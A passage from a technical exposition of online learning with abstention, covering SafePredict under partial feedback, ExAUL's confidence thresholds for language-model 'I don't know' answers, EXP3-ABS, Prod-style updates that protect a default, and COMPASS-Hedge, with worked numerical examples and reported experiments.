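Kocak and colleagues assume full feedback for SafePredict, and the disagreement rule also needs it. But a refusal often hides the label, as when a bank turns down a loan or a chatbot withholds an answer that the user would have rated. With such partial feedback, the loss ℓ in the update is usually missing when w_P is low.

### How the plain method gets stuck

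When a refused case has no label, the simplest option is to skip the update and leave w_P unchanged. Suppose a bad start has pushed w_P down to a floor of 5/T, which is 0.0001 in a stream of 50,000 rounds. If w_P stays there, the expected number of releases, and so of labels, is five in the whole stream. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.5, five correct predictions raise w_P only to 0.00011.

With full feedback, a predictor that had stopped making errors would return to even odds after 368 rounds. When refused cases go unlabelled, it needs 368 correct releases, and the first takes 10,000 rounds on average. Returning to even odds then takes about 400,000 rounds, eight times the length of the stream.

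If the floor's transfer continues during unlabelled rounds, w_P starts moving again, but it rises by about 0.0001 per round and no losses lower it until the next release. For a predictor that errs 25 percent of the time, w_P settles near 0.034. The system then releases about 1,700 predictions in 50,000 rounds, compared with about 50 under full feedback, and excess errors rise from about 10 to about 340.

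### Labelling a sample of the refusals

If someone can find out the truth about a refused case, the system can request labels for a random sample. Let q be the chance that a refused case gets a label. The chance of seeing the label in a given round is then

π = w_P + w_D · q

The program divides each observed loss by π and uses zero when there is no label:

```
if the prediction was released, or the case is in the sample:
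    observe the loss ℓ
    estimate = ℓ / (w_P + (1 − w_P)·q)
otherwise:
    estimate = 0
update w_P as usual, with the estimate in place of ℓ
```

This is inverse-probability weighting. The program observes the loss ℓ with probability π and multiplies it by 1/π, so the estimate equals ℓ on average. If it observes one loss in ten, it counts each observed error ten times to account for the nine it probably missed.

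The drawback is variance. If the predictor makes 25 errors in 1,000 rounds, half of what a 5 percent target allows, the estimated total averages 25, but its spread grows quickly as labels become scarce.

| Chance of seeing a label (π) | Labels in 1,000 rounds | Estimated loss for one observed error | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 | 5 |
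| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50 | 35 |

In the last row, the sample has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors, in which case the predictor looks perfect. If it contains one error, the estimated loss of 50 lowers the log odds by 25 at η = 0.5, and w_P takes 999 rounds without another observed error to recover. A system with few labels therefore needs a much smaller learning rate.

With this change, SafePredict's error guarantee still holds as an average over runs, provided that η is below about 0.9. The inequality between the gap and the variance also holds, because the estimates can be very large only when w_P is small. But the variance term can be up to about 1/q times as large, so at the best learning rate the allowed excess grows by a factor of up to √(1/q). For example, labelling one refusal in ten can make the allowed excess about three times as large.

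### When only releases bring labels

A bank cannot get a label for a loan it refuses, because the outcome exists only if it makes the loan. One option is to raise the floor on w_P, but this also loosens the error guarantee. If w_P never falls below 0.01, a stream of 50,000 rounds is expected to yield at least 500 labels. If the predictor is wrong 25 percent of the time, 125 of those 500 releases would be errors, 100 more than a 5 percent target allows. Sampling 1 percent of refusals for labelling would yield about as many labels without releasing those errors, so sampling is better whenever it is possible.

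The other option is to set q to zero in the program above, so that π equals w_P. The system no longer gets stuck, because each unlabelled refusal counts as zero loss for the predictor and ε for the default, which raises the odds of release. But an error released at w_P = 0.01 counts as a loss of 100.

This method is essentially Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandit problems, in which a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he played. A variant called Exp3-IX divides by the probability plus a small number γ. This makes the estimates slightly too low but keeps them from exceeding 1/γ.

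### Learning from one answer about many thresholds

Another way to learn more from each label is to consider many related refusal rules at once. ExAUL, Lee and colleagues' algorithm for deciding when a language model should say "I don't know", uses evenly spaced confidence thresholds from 0 to 1 as its experts, normally 1,000 of them. In each round the system draws a threshold according to the weights and gives the model's answer if its confidence score is at least that high. A user then marks the answer right or wrong.

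Scores are always below 1, so the threshold at 1 refuses every question and plays the part of SafePredict's default. The loss depends on a trade-off weight λ:

| Outcome | Loss | Loss for ε = 0.05 and λ = 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.994 |
| "I don't know" | (1 + λε)/(1 + λ) | 0.055 |

When λ is very large, an "I don't know" has a loss of ε, like a refusal in SafePredict. A smaller λ adds a further penalty for refusing. Answering and refusing have the same expected loss when the chance of error is ε + 1/λ, so a smaller λ in effect relaxes the target. Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, or 173 for 30,000 questions, which raises the break-even point from 5 to about 5.6 percent. With λ = 10, it would be 15 percent.

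Any regret bound for these losses gives a limit on errors. Suppose the system gives A answers in T rounds, and E of them are wrong. Multiplied by 1 + λ, its total loss is

(T − A) + λE + λε(T − A)

The threshold that always refuses has a total of T + λεT on the same scale. The system's total can exceed this by at most (1 + λ) times its regret. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by λ gives

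E − εA ≤ A/λ + (1 + 1/λ) · regret

The left-hand side is the number of excess errors. As in SafePredict's proof, most of the losses from refusals cancel because one expert always refuses. Dividing by A gives a bound on the excess error rate.

The system must still keep its regret low with few labels. If the confidence score is 0.6 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.6 would have released the same answer, so one response reveals the loss for all of them. If it refuses, every threshold above 0.6 would have refused too. Lee and colleagues call this "feedback unlocking". ExAUL divides the loss by γ plus the combined weight of all thresholds on the same side of the score as the threshold it drew, instead of using only that threshold's weight.

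For example, suppose there are five thresholds, with ε = 0.05, λ = 173 and a score of 0.6. If the system gives a wrong answer, the estimated losses, leaving out γ, are as follows.

| Threshold | Weight | Decision | Estimate if the system learns only about the threshold it drew (0.25) | Estimate with unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Answer | 0 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | Answer | 4.97 | 1.66 |
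| 0.5 | 0.3 | Answer | 0 | 1.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 questions, the main term of the regret bound is about 1,800 with unlocking and about 41,000 without it. The second figure is larger than the number of questions, so the bound guarantees nothing without unlocking. ExAUL could use more information, because the loss for refusing is known without a label, but it leaves the refusing thresholds at zero in rounds where it answers.

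Unlocking doesn't reveal whether a withheld answer was right. If the thresholds that would answer have a combined weight of only 0.0001, the system at first refuses almost every question. Each refusal adds to the refusing thresholds' losses, so weight gradually moves back to the thresholds that would answer. With ε = 0.05 and the settings for 30,000 questions, the first answer comes after about 2,200 rounds on average, compared with 10,000 if the weights stayed fixed.

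### Question-answering tests

In the revised version of the paper, Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The confidence score measures how well an answer agrees with five other answers sampled from the same model. They compared ExAUL with a method that always answers, Exp3-IX without unlocking, and a method that has full feedback. The table gives error rates among answered questions for 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with a target of 20 percent.

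| System | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Exp3-IX, no unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Exponential weights, full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL met the target with both models, while the version without unlocking missed it with both. Lee and colleagues also ran that version for three million rounds and concluded that it needs a very long stream to control errors reliably.

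In a smaller test, Lee and colleagues split long answers by GPT-5.4-nano into 3,528 factual claims and ran through them five times, with a target of 30 percent.

| System | Error rate on released claims | Claims withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 47.8% | 0% |
| Exp3-IX, no unlocking | 35.6% | 41.5% |
| ExAUL | 25.4% | 68.2% |
| Exponential weights, full feedback | 21.1% | 73.8% |

ExAUL ended well below the target but withheld more than two thirds of the claims. With a perfect confidence score, it could have reached 30 percent by withholding about a quarter of them. Some of the gap comes from the imperfect score, and some from the algorithm being stricter than the target requires.

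In a simulated conversation, GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a series of text passages and GPT-5.4 answered them. After 15,000 rounds, ExAUL's error rate had fallen to about 11 percent, slightly above the 10 percent target. Always answering gave an error rate of about 19 percent.

In another simulation, a language model chose questions to defeat ExAUL. It began with hard questions, which made ExAUL refuse more often, and then mixed in easy questions with low confidence scores. The error rate stayed below the 20 percent target. This is a weaker test than the theorem's worst case, because the attacking model had access only to past decisions, not to the algorithm or the confidence scores.

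The main tests are limited by their labels, which came from GPT-5.4-nano and agreed with human annotators on about 92 percent of some 4,300 answers. An 8 percent disagreement is large compared with a 5 or 10 percent target, so error rates measured with human labels could differ noticeably. Lee and colleagues also deliberately flipped some labels and measured errors against the unflipped ones. ExAUL exceeded the target by at most 0.8 percentage points with up to 10 percent of labels flipped, and by at most 2.9 points with 20 percent flipped.

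A more basic failure occurs when many answers have the same score. With GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, 44.5 percent of answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8 percent of those were wrong. Every threshold below 1 releases all of them. For a target much below 14.8 percent, the only safe choice is to refuse everything, and ExAUL moves towards doing so. The few answers it still gives as it learns to refuse can have a high error rate, even though the number of excess errors stays within the bound. More feedback can't separate tied answers, so such a system needs a better score.

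### A price for refusing, and no label afterwards

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, studied the same kind of feedback with a fixed penalty c for each refusal. Each expert in their pool combines a predictor with its own rule for refusing. If the learner predicts, the label reveals every expert's loss. If the learner refuses, it knows only the losses of the experts that also refused, which are all c.

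Their algorithm EXP3-ABS divides each loss by the probability of observing it. For K experts, it has

regret ≤ √(2(c² + 1) · T · log(K))

With 10 experts, c = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 231, compared with 107 for ordinary exponential weights under full feedback. Hiding the labels only about doubles the bound. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner has a far lower bound of 11.5 at this penalty, but it sees every label and competes only with experts that never refuse. Neu and Zhivotovskiy say it is unclear whether a bound of that kind is possible in the setting of Cortes and colleagues.

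A learner that averages only the losses it observes, without weighting them, can get permanently stuck even on i.i.d. data. Cortes and colleagues describe an example with two experts, and the numbers added to it here are invented. Half of the cases are of type A and half of type B, and c = 0.4.

| Expert | Loss on type A | Loss on type B | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% errors | Always refuses (0.4) | 0.25 |
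| Blue | 30% errors | No errors | 0.15 |

Blue is better overall, but if the first cases are mostly of type A, Red looks better and the learner follows it. Red refuses on type B cases, so the learner gets no label and cannot count Blue's correct predictions. Blue's estimated loss stays at 0.30 while Red's rises only to 0.25, so the learner keeps following Red.

The algorithm UCB-GT avoids this mistake by sharing feedback between two experts only if past cases suggest that when one refuses, the other nearly always does too. In tests on ten datasets with 2,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, it beat two methods that were more cautious on every dataset. On most datasets, it did nearly as well as a learner that always saw the label.

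If one fixed rule determines all the labels without noise, a learner can work with even less feedback. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend their method for streams with adversarially inserted cases to a "censored" setting, where the learner sees a label only if it makes a prediction. The guarantees are nearly the same as with full feedback. Yu and Blanchard explain that a history of only labelled cases would be biased, because the learner's own decisions determined which cases got labels. They therefore store every case without its label and use labels only after mistakes, to eliminate candidate rules. SafePredict can't learn from mistakes alone, because w_P rises only with evidence of correct predictions.

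### Labels only after a refusal

Sometimes the learner gets a label only when it refuses. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smart speaker that handles easy requests itself and sends harder ones to an accurate model in the cloud. The speaker gets a reliable label only for the requests it sends on.

SafePredict then has the opposite problem: it can keep using a predictor that has broken down for a long time. At w_P = 0.9999, the expected number of labels in 50,000 rounds is five. Capping w_P at 0.99 would provide a label for about one case in a hundred, but if the predictor failed completely, SafePredict would still issue about 99 wrong predictions before receiving the first label.

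Gangrade and colleagues assume a pool of N classifiers that can each refuse, at least one of which never makes a mistake. The learner compares itself with whichever error-free classifier refuses least. It works as follows:

1. Keep every classifier that has not yet made an observed mistake.
2. If all of these give the same response to the current case, use it.
3. Otherwise refuse with probability r, observe the label and discard every classifier that was wrong.
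4. If the learner doesn't refuse in step 3, release any label that one of the remaining classifiers proposes.

The learner catches each classifier mistake with probability r, so a classifier causes at most 1/r − 1 unobserved mistakes on average. The learner's expected mistakes are therefore at most (N − 1)(1/r − 1), and its expected extra refusals at most rT. With 10 classifiers, 10,000 rounds and r = √(N/T) ≈ 0.032, the limits are about 280 mistakes and 316 extra refusals. With 600 classifiers and the same formula for r, they rise to about 1,850 and 2,450, because the mistakes of each classifier are bounded separately and then added up.

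Raising r reduces mistakes but increases refusals. Gangrade and colleagues prove that the product of the two bounds must grow at least in proportion to T, so no method can do better on both. They also tried weights based on estimated losses, using the Prod update, which is closely related to exponential weights. The resulting bound depends on N only through its logarithm, but the larger of its two counts grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

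Gangrade and colleagues ran experiments on images and on gas-sensor readings. None of the 600 classifiers was free of mistakes, so they discarded a classifier only when its observed mistakes exceeded a small allowance. The learner came close to the best combinations of mistakes and refusals that any classifier achieved in hindsight, but the theorems don't cover this relaxed rule.

### Matching the method to the feedback

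| When the label arrives | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | SafePredict for an error target, or the rule of Neu and Zhivotovskiy for a fixed penalty | Someone has to label every refusal |
| After releases and a random sample of refusals | SafePredict with inverse-probability weights | High variance when the sample is small |
| Only after releases, with an error target | ExAUL | Needs a useful confidence score and a long stream |
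| Only after releases, with a fixed penalty per refusal | EXP3-ABS | No limit on the error rate |
| Only after releases, with one fixed rule behind all labels | The censored method of Yu and Blanchard | No noisy labels |
| Only after refusals | The method of Gangrade and colleagues | Needs an error-free classifier in the pool |

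## Using a default that makes its own predictions

Some systems can't refuse to answer a case. Their default can instead be something that makes its own predictions, such as the older model a hospital wants to replace, a standard treatment protocol or a fund that tracks a market index. In each round, the system uses the new predictor's answer with probability w_P and the default's answer otherwise.

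A default that makes its own predictions has losses that vary from round to round and may be large. The goal also changes, because there is no target error rate. The system should never do much worse than the default, and it should do better when the new predictor is better. Ideally, its total loss exceeds the default's by at most a small constant, however long the stream.

### Why exponential weights falls short

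The standard bound limits the excess loss over the default to log(1/w_D,1)/η + ηT/8, and the second term grows with the length of the stream. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) uses a simple sequence to show that the excess loss itself can grow this way. Suppose the default is wrong in every odd round and the new predictor in every even round. If w_P starts at 0.5 and η = 0.1, each of the default's errors raises w_P to 0.525 just before the new predictor makes an error. After 10,000 rounds the mixture's expected number of errors is 5,125, compared with 5,000 each for the default and the new predictor.

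A smaller η reduces the excess, to about one error at η = 0.0008, but at that rate the system barely learns. If the predictor made 200 fewer errors than the default in 10,000 rounds, w_P would rise only from 0.5 to 0.54. A low starting weight doesn't solve the problem either, because the alternation can begin once w_P has risen to around 0.5.

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this trade-off affects every method whose weights depend only on the difference between two experts' totals. For such methods, the product of the regret against the better expert and the regret against the average of the two grows at least in proportion to T.

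### The Prod update

Prod, an update from the same paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues as the variance-based learning rate, multiplies weights by 1 plus η times a gain instead of by an exponential. Even-Dar and colleagues adapted it to protect a default by measuring every gain relative to the default's. The default's own weight then never changes:

```
choose η (at most 0.5) and starting weights v_P and v_D that sum to 1
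for each round:
    w_P = v_P / (v_P + v_D)
    use the new predictor's answer with probability w_P,
        otherwise the default's
    observe both losses, ℓ_P and ℓ_D
    v_P = v_P · (1 + η·(ℓ_D − ℓ_P))
```

Each round therefore multiplies the odds w_P/w_D by 1 + η(ℓ_D − ℓ_P), whereas exponential weights would multiply them by e^(η(ℓ_D − ℓ_P)). The two factors are close when η is small, but not equal. At η = 0.1, a round in which only the default is wrong multiplies the odds by 1.1, and a round in which only the new predictor is wrong multiplies them by 0.9. Together, these two rounds lower the odds by 1 percent, whereas under exponential weights they would cancel exactly.

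On the alternating sequence, this small loss keeps lowering w_P until the system almost always uses the default. The total excess levels off at about 4.9 errors, compared with 125 for exponential weights after 10,000 rounds.

### Why the excess stops growing

The proof takes only a few lines. Let g = w_P · (ℓ_D − ℓ_P), which is the mixture's expected gain over the default in one round. The update adds v_P · η(ℓ_D − ℓ_P) to the total weight, so it multiplies the total by 1 + ηg. The total starts at 1 and can never fall below the default's fixed weight, w_D,1. Since 1 + x is never larger than e^x,

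w_D,1 ≤ (1 + ηg_1) · (1 + ηg_2) · … · (1 + ηg_T) ≤ e^(η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T))

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

expected total loss ≤ default's total loss + log(1/w_D,1)/η

The number of rounds doesn't appear, because the proof never uses the mix loss and so has no gaps to add up.

The comparison with the new predictor does have a second term. The total weight is also at least v_P, and log(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x is −½ or more, so

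expected total loss ≤ new predictor's total loss + log(1/w_P,1)/η + ηS

where S is the sum of (ℓ_D − ℓ_P)² over all rounds. With losses of 0 or 1, S is the number of rounds in which exactly one of the two is wrong. A new predictor that rarely departs from the default therefore adds little to the bound.

Livni and Singla (2026) rely on this property in *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview*. They build a hierarchy of classifiers in which each level corrects the one below, and run a copy of Prod at every level. A correction adds to S only in the rounds where it changes the prediction, so many levels of rare corrections cause little extra loss.

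### How much better the new predictor must be

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans. Its older model is wrong on 600 and the new model on 400, including 100 on which both are wrong. There are then 800 split cases, in which exactly one model is right. The new model is right in 500 of them, or 62.5 percent. If the starting weights are equal, the final odds are (1 + η)^500 · (1 − η)^300, regardless of the order of the cases.

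| η | Error limit from the older model's total | Error limit from the new model's total | Share of split cases the new model must win | Final w_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 601 | 801 | 63.1% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 607 | 487 | 52.5% | above 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 635 | 451 | 50.5% | 0.98 |

At η = 0.5, the new model falls just short of the required share of 63.1 percent, and the system returns to the older model even though the new one makes a third fewer errors. The limit on extra errors is very tight, but the hospital loses most of the benefit of its new model. At η = 0.1, the system may make up to seven more errors than the older model, and it ends up relying on the new model.

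### Starting close to the default

Unless the new predictor starts with a low weight, the guarantee weakens as η shrinks, because log(2)/η grows. D-Prod, the full version of the method by Even-Dar and colleagues, avoids this by giving the default a starting weight of 1 − η and dividing the remaining η equally among N experts. The excess over the default is then at most log(1/(1 − η))/η, which is no more than 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for η up to ½ and approaches 1 as η shrinks. The default can be any fixed mixture of the experts, such as their average.

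Sani, Neu and Lazaric, in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization* (2014), observe that the proof doesn't require the default to be fixed. In their version, (A,B)-Prod, the default and the new predictor can each be any strategy, including a learning algorithm. If C is an upper limit on the default's total loss, they set η to ½√(log(C)/C) and give the new predictor a starting weight of η. The mixture's expected loss then exceeds the default's by at most 1.39 and the new predictor's by at most 2√(C log C). For the hospital, with C = 600, the second bound is 124 errors.

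Constant regret against the default requires somewhat more regret against the best expert. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that if a method keeps its regret against the best expert to order √T, its regret against the average must also be of order √T in the worst case. The extra factor of √(log C) in the regret against the best expert is what makes constant regret against the default possible.

Sani and colleagues mainly use the method to protect a bold strategy, follow-the-leader, which is their default. The alternative is AdaHedge. They tested the pair on four artificial sequences of 2,000 rounds that de Rooij and colleagues designed. On the first, follow-the-leader's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and (A,B)-Prod soon moved to AdaHedge. On two others, AdaHedge's regret grew like √T while follow-the-leader's stayed constant, and (A,B)-Prod's regret also levelled off. A version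 with exponential weights in place of Prod did about as badly as AdaHedge on those two sequences, so the choice of update matters in practice as well as in the proof. FlipFlop, de Rooij and colleagues' method for the same problem, did slightly better than (A,B)-Prod on three sequences and worse on the first.

### Sensitivity to the starting weight

Anderson and Leith (2019), in *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently*, argue that (A,B)-Prod's low regret comes mostly from the starting weight. In one of their examples, the regret stays constant when the new predictor starts at η, but grows like √T when both sides start at 0.5 and nothing else changes. The bound explains why. The next table gives the allowed excess over the default when the user knows only that the default's loss is at most 1 per round, so C = T.

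| Rounds | η | New predictor starts at η | Both start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1.0 | 373 |

Equal starting weights cause problems only when η shrinks with the length of the stream. In the hospital example η stays fixed, so they are harmless.

A low starting weight delays the benefit of a better predictor. With C = 600 and evenly spread errors, the w_P of the hospital's new model starts at 0.05 and reaches 0.5 after about 3,100 scans. If the hospital uses C = 10,000 because it has no better limit, η and the starting weight are both lower, and w_P would take about 14,200 scans to reach 0.5, which is more scans than the stream contains. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the default's loss is rarely available and give a version that adjusts its learning rate during the run.

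The user also has to decide which strategy to protect. When Anderson and Leith swap the two strategies in their example, so that the better one is no longer the default, the regret again grows like √T. Their alternative uses gradient steps, doesn't need to know the length of the stream, and can move all the weight to one strategy in a finite number of rounds. Its regret stays constant if one strategy keeps a large enough lead or if the two remain close together. But in the worst case its excess loss over either strategy can be about 4.5√T, or 450 in 10,000 rounds, so it doesn't offer the same protection as Prod.

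### Derivation: Prod with a refusing default

The proof also works for SafePredict's refusing default, whose loss is ε in every round. What follows is a derivation from that proof, not a published theorem about SafePredict. The odds of release are now multiplied by 1 + η(ε − ℓ) in each round. The charges for refusals cancel as in SafePredict's own proof, which leaves

L* − εT* ≤ log(1/w_D,1)/η

With ε = 0.05, η = 0.5 and a starting weight of 0.5, the expected errors exceed ε times the expected releases by at most 1.39, however long the stream is. For 200 expected releases, this means the error rate exceeds ε by at most 0.7 percentage points. SafePredict's refined bound on this excess is about 11 points for the same number of releases, even at its best learning rate.

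The rule is also valid with a fixed η, so it needs no doubling trick. The alternating opponent's sequence repeats a cycle of one error followed by 19 correct predictions. On this sequence, SafePredict at η = 0.5 keeps releasing predictions with a 5.7 percent error rate. Under Prod, each 20-round cycle lowers the odds by 16 percent, so releases dwindle before the excess can build up.

The price is that some acceptable predictors no longer pass. At η = 0.5, an error multiplies the odds by 0.525 and a correct prediction multiplies them by 1.025, so it takes 26 correct predictions to offset one error instead of 19. In the long run, w_P grows only if the predictor's error rate p satisfies

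p < log(1 + ηε) / (log(1 + ηε) − log(1 − η(1 − ε)))

| η | Limit on excess errors | Correct predictions per error | Error rate needed for w_P to grow | Refusals of a predictor with 2.5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 26.1 | below 3.7% | 87 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 20.0 | below 4.8% | 290 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 19.2 | below 4.95% | 1,400 |

The last column assumes equal starting weights and evenly spread errors. SafePredict would refuse such a predictor about 55 times at η = 0.5 and 277 times at η = 0.1, so Prod adds few refusals when the predictor's error rate is well below the target.

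The difference is much larger when the predictor's error rate is near the target. A predictor with a 4.5 percent error rate meets the 5 percent target, and SafePredict at η = 0.5 eventually releases nearly all of that predictor's predictions. Prod at the same learning rate eventually refuses nearly all of them. At η = 0.1, Prod does accept the predictor, but only after about 2,600 refusals. In Prod, unlike in SafePredict, the learning rate also sets the margin by which the predictor must beat the target. This margin is about ηε(1 − ε)/2 when η is small.

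A weight floor still works and adds αT/η to the limit on excess errors, as in SafePredict. With η = 0.5, equal starting weights and α = 5/T, the limit rises from 1.39 to 11.4 errors.

The proof also covers several predictors. A hospital could give refusal a starting weight of 0.5 and divide the rest between its older and newer models. At η = 0.5, the two models' combined released errors would still exceed the target by at most 1.39 on average. There appear to be no published experiments with Prod and a refusing default, so it is unclear how often real predictors would have error rates between the required rate and the target.

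Research on auctions offers a close parallel. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who bids in a long series of auctions against a seller who may try to exploit the bidding algorithm. A buyer who always bids zero pays nothing but rarely wins. Cai and colleagues prove that the seller's revenue exceeds what the best single-auction mechanism would earn by at most the buyer's regret against always bidding zero, measured on a linear approximation of the buyer's utility.

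They therefore run (A,B)-Prod with zero bids as the default. This limits the seller's extra revenue to a constant, while the buyer's regret against the best bidding strategy is of order √(T(log K + log T)) for K possible positive bids. With exponential weights, their bounds on both quantities are of order √(T log K). Like refusing, bidding zero is safe by construction but of little use alone, which makes it a good default to protect.

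### COMPASS-Hedge

Prod's guarantees don't ensure especially low regret when the data are i.i.d. and one expert is clearly best. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) adds such low regret as a third aim. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, mixes a default with Hedge, which is exponential weights over a pool of experts. COMPASS-Hedge gives Hedge a larger share only after the default has fallen well behind the best expert.

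The method builds on Phased Aggression, another algorithm by Even-Dar and colleagues. Suppose Hedge's regret against the best expert never exceeds R = 64. In the first phase, Hedge gets 1/64 of the weight and the default gets the rest, so the mixture can fall at most 64/64 = 1 behind the default. The phase ends only when the best expert has beaten the default by 2R = 128. By then, Hedge must have beaten the default by at least 64, so the mixture has beaten the default by at least 1.

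The second phase doubles Hedge's share to 2/64, so the mixture can lose at most 2 during the phase and gains at least 2 if the phase ends. In the fourth phase the mixture can lose 8, but it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. It is therefore never more than 1 behind the default. Hedge restarts at the beginning of each phase, and its share never goes down.

Phased Aggression needs to know R in advance, and the right value may be of order √T on adversarial data but much smaller on easy data. COMPASS-Hedge starts with a guess of 2 and tracks Hedge's actual regret. When the regret exceeds the guess, the algorithm begins a new stage, doubles the guess until it is large enough and returns Hedge's share to a low value. This resembles the doubling trick, but the observed regret triggers the restarts. Hu and colleagues prove three guarantees for N experts:

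| Comparison | Assumption | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None about how the losses arise | log² T |
| Best expert | The environment reacts only mildly to the learner | √(T log N) · log² T |
| Best expert | i.i.d. losses, with one expert better than all others by a margin Δ | log(N) · log²(T)/Δ |

Running the algorithm doesn't require knowing T, Δ or which assumption holds. The second guarantee allows the expected losses to depend on past events, provided the total effect over any interval is at most of the order of the square root of the interval's length. An opponent who reacts strongly to every change in the weights could violate this condition. The third guarantee doesn't cover pools in which two experts tie for best.

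The logarithmic factors are large for streams of ordinary length. The abstract describes the regret against the default as constant "up to logarithmic factors", but log² T is about 85 for 10,000 rounds, close to √T = 100, and it exceeds √T for streams shorter than about 5,500 rounds. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the expression for the second guarantee is about 12,900, more than the number of rounds. The theorem leaves out constants, so these figures show only how the bounds scale. (A,B)-Prod has an explicit limit of 1.39 on its regret against the default, so it is the safer choice when that comparison matters most.

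Hu and colleagues also tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, using an index fund (SPY) as the market benchmark. They report that it stayed near the fund throughout and closely tracked NVIDIA, the best stock in hindsight, while two versions of Hedge had large regret against both. These two results are hard to reconcile because NVIDIA's shares rose far more than the index, so a strategy that kept close to NVIDIA should have beaten the fund by a wide margin. The clearer finding is that COMPASS-Hedge did better than ordinary Hedge on both comparisons.

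It is not known whether the logarithmic factors are necessary. They come from having to guess the scale of Hedge's regret. Hu and colleagues suggest that a Prod-style update might avoid them by building the protection into the weights, but nobody has yet shown that such an update can meet all three aims.

All these methods need full feedback on both the default and the alternatives, which doctors lack when they use treatment protocols. Hu and colleagues suggest that models could estimate how the patient would have responded to another dose. The guarantee would then cover the estimated losses, not the real ones.

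Hu and colleagues note that if the system observes only the loss of the option it chose, constant regret against a single fixed default means regret proportional to T against some other option in the worst case. Sani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the system can observe the loss of a second option in each round.
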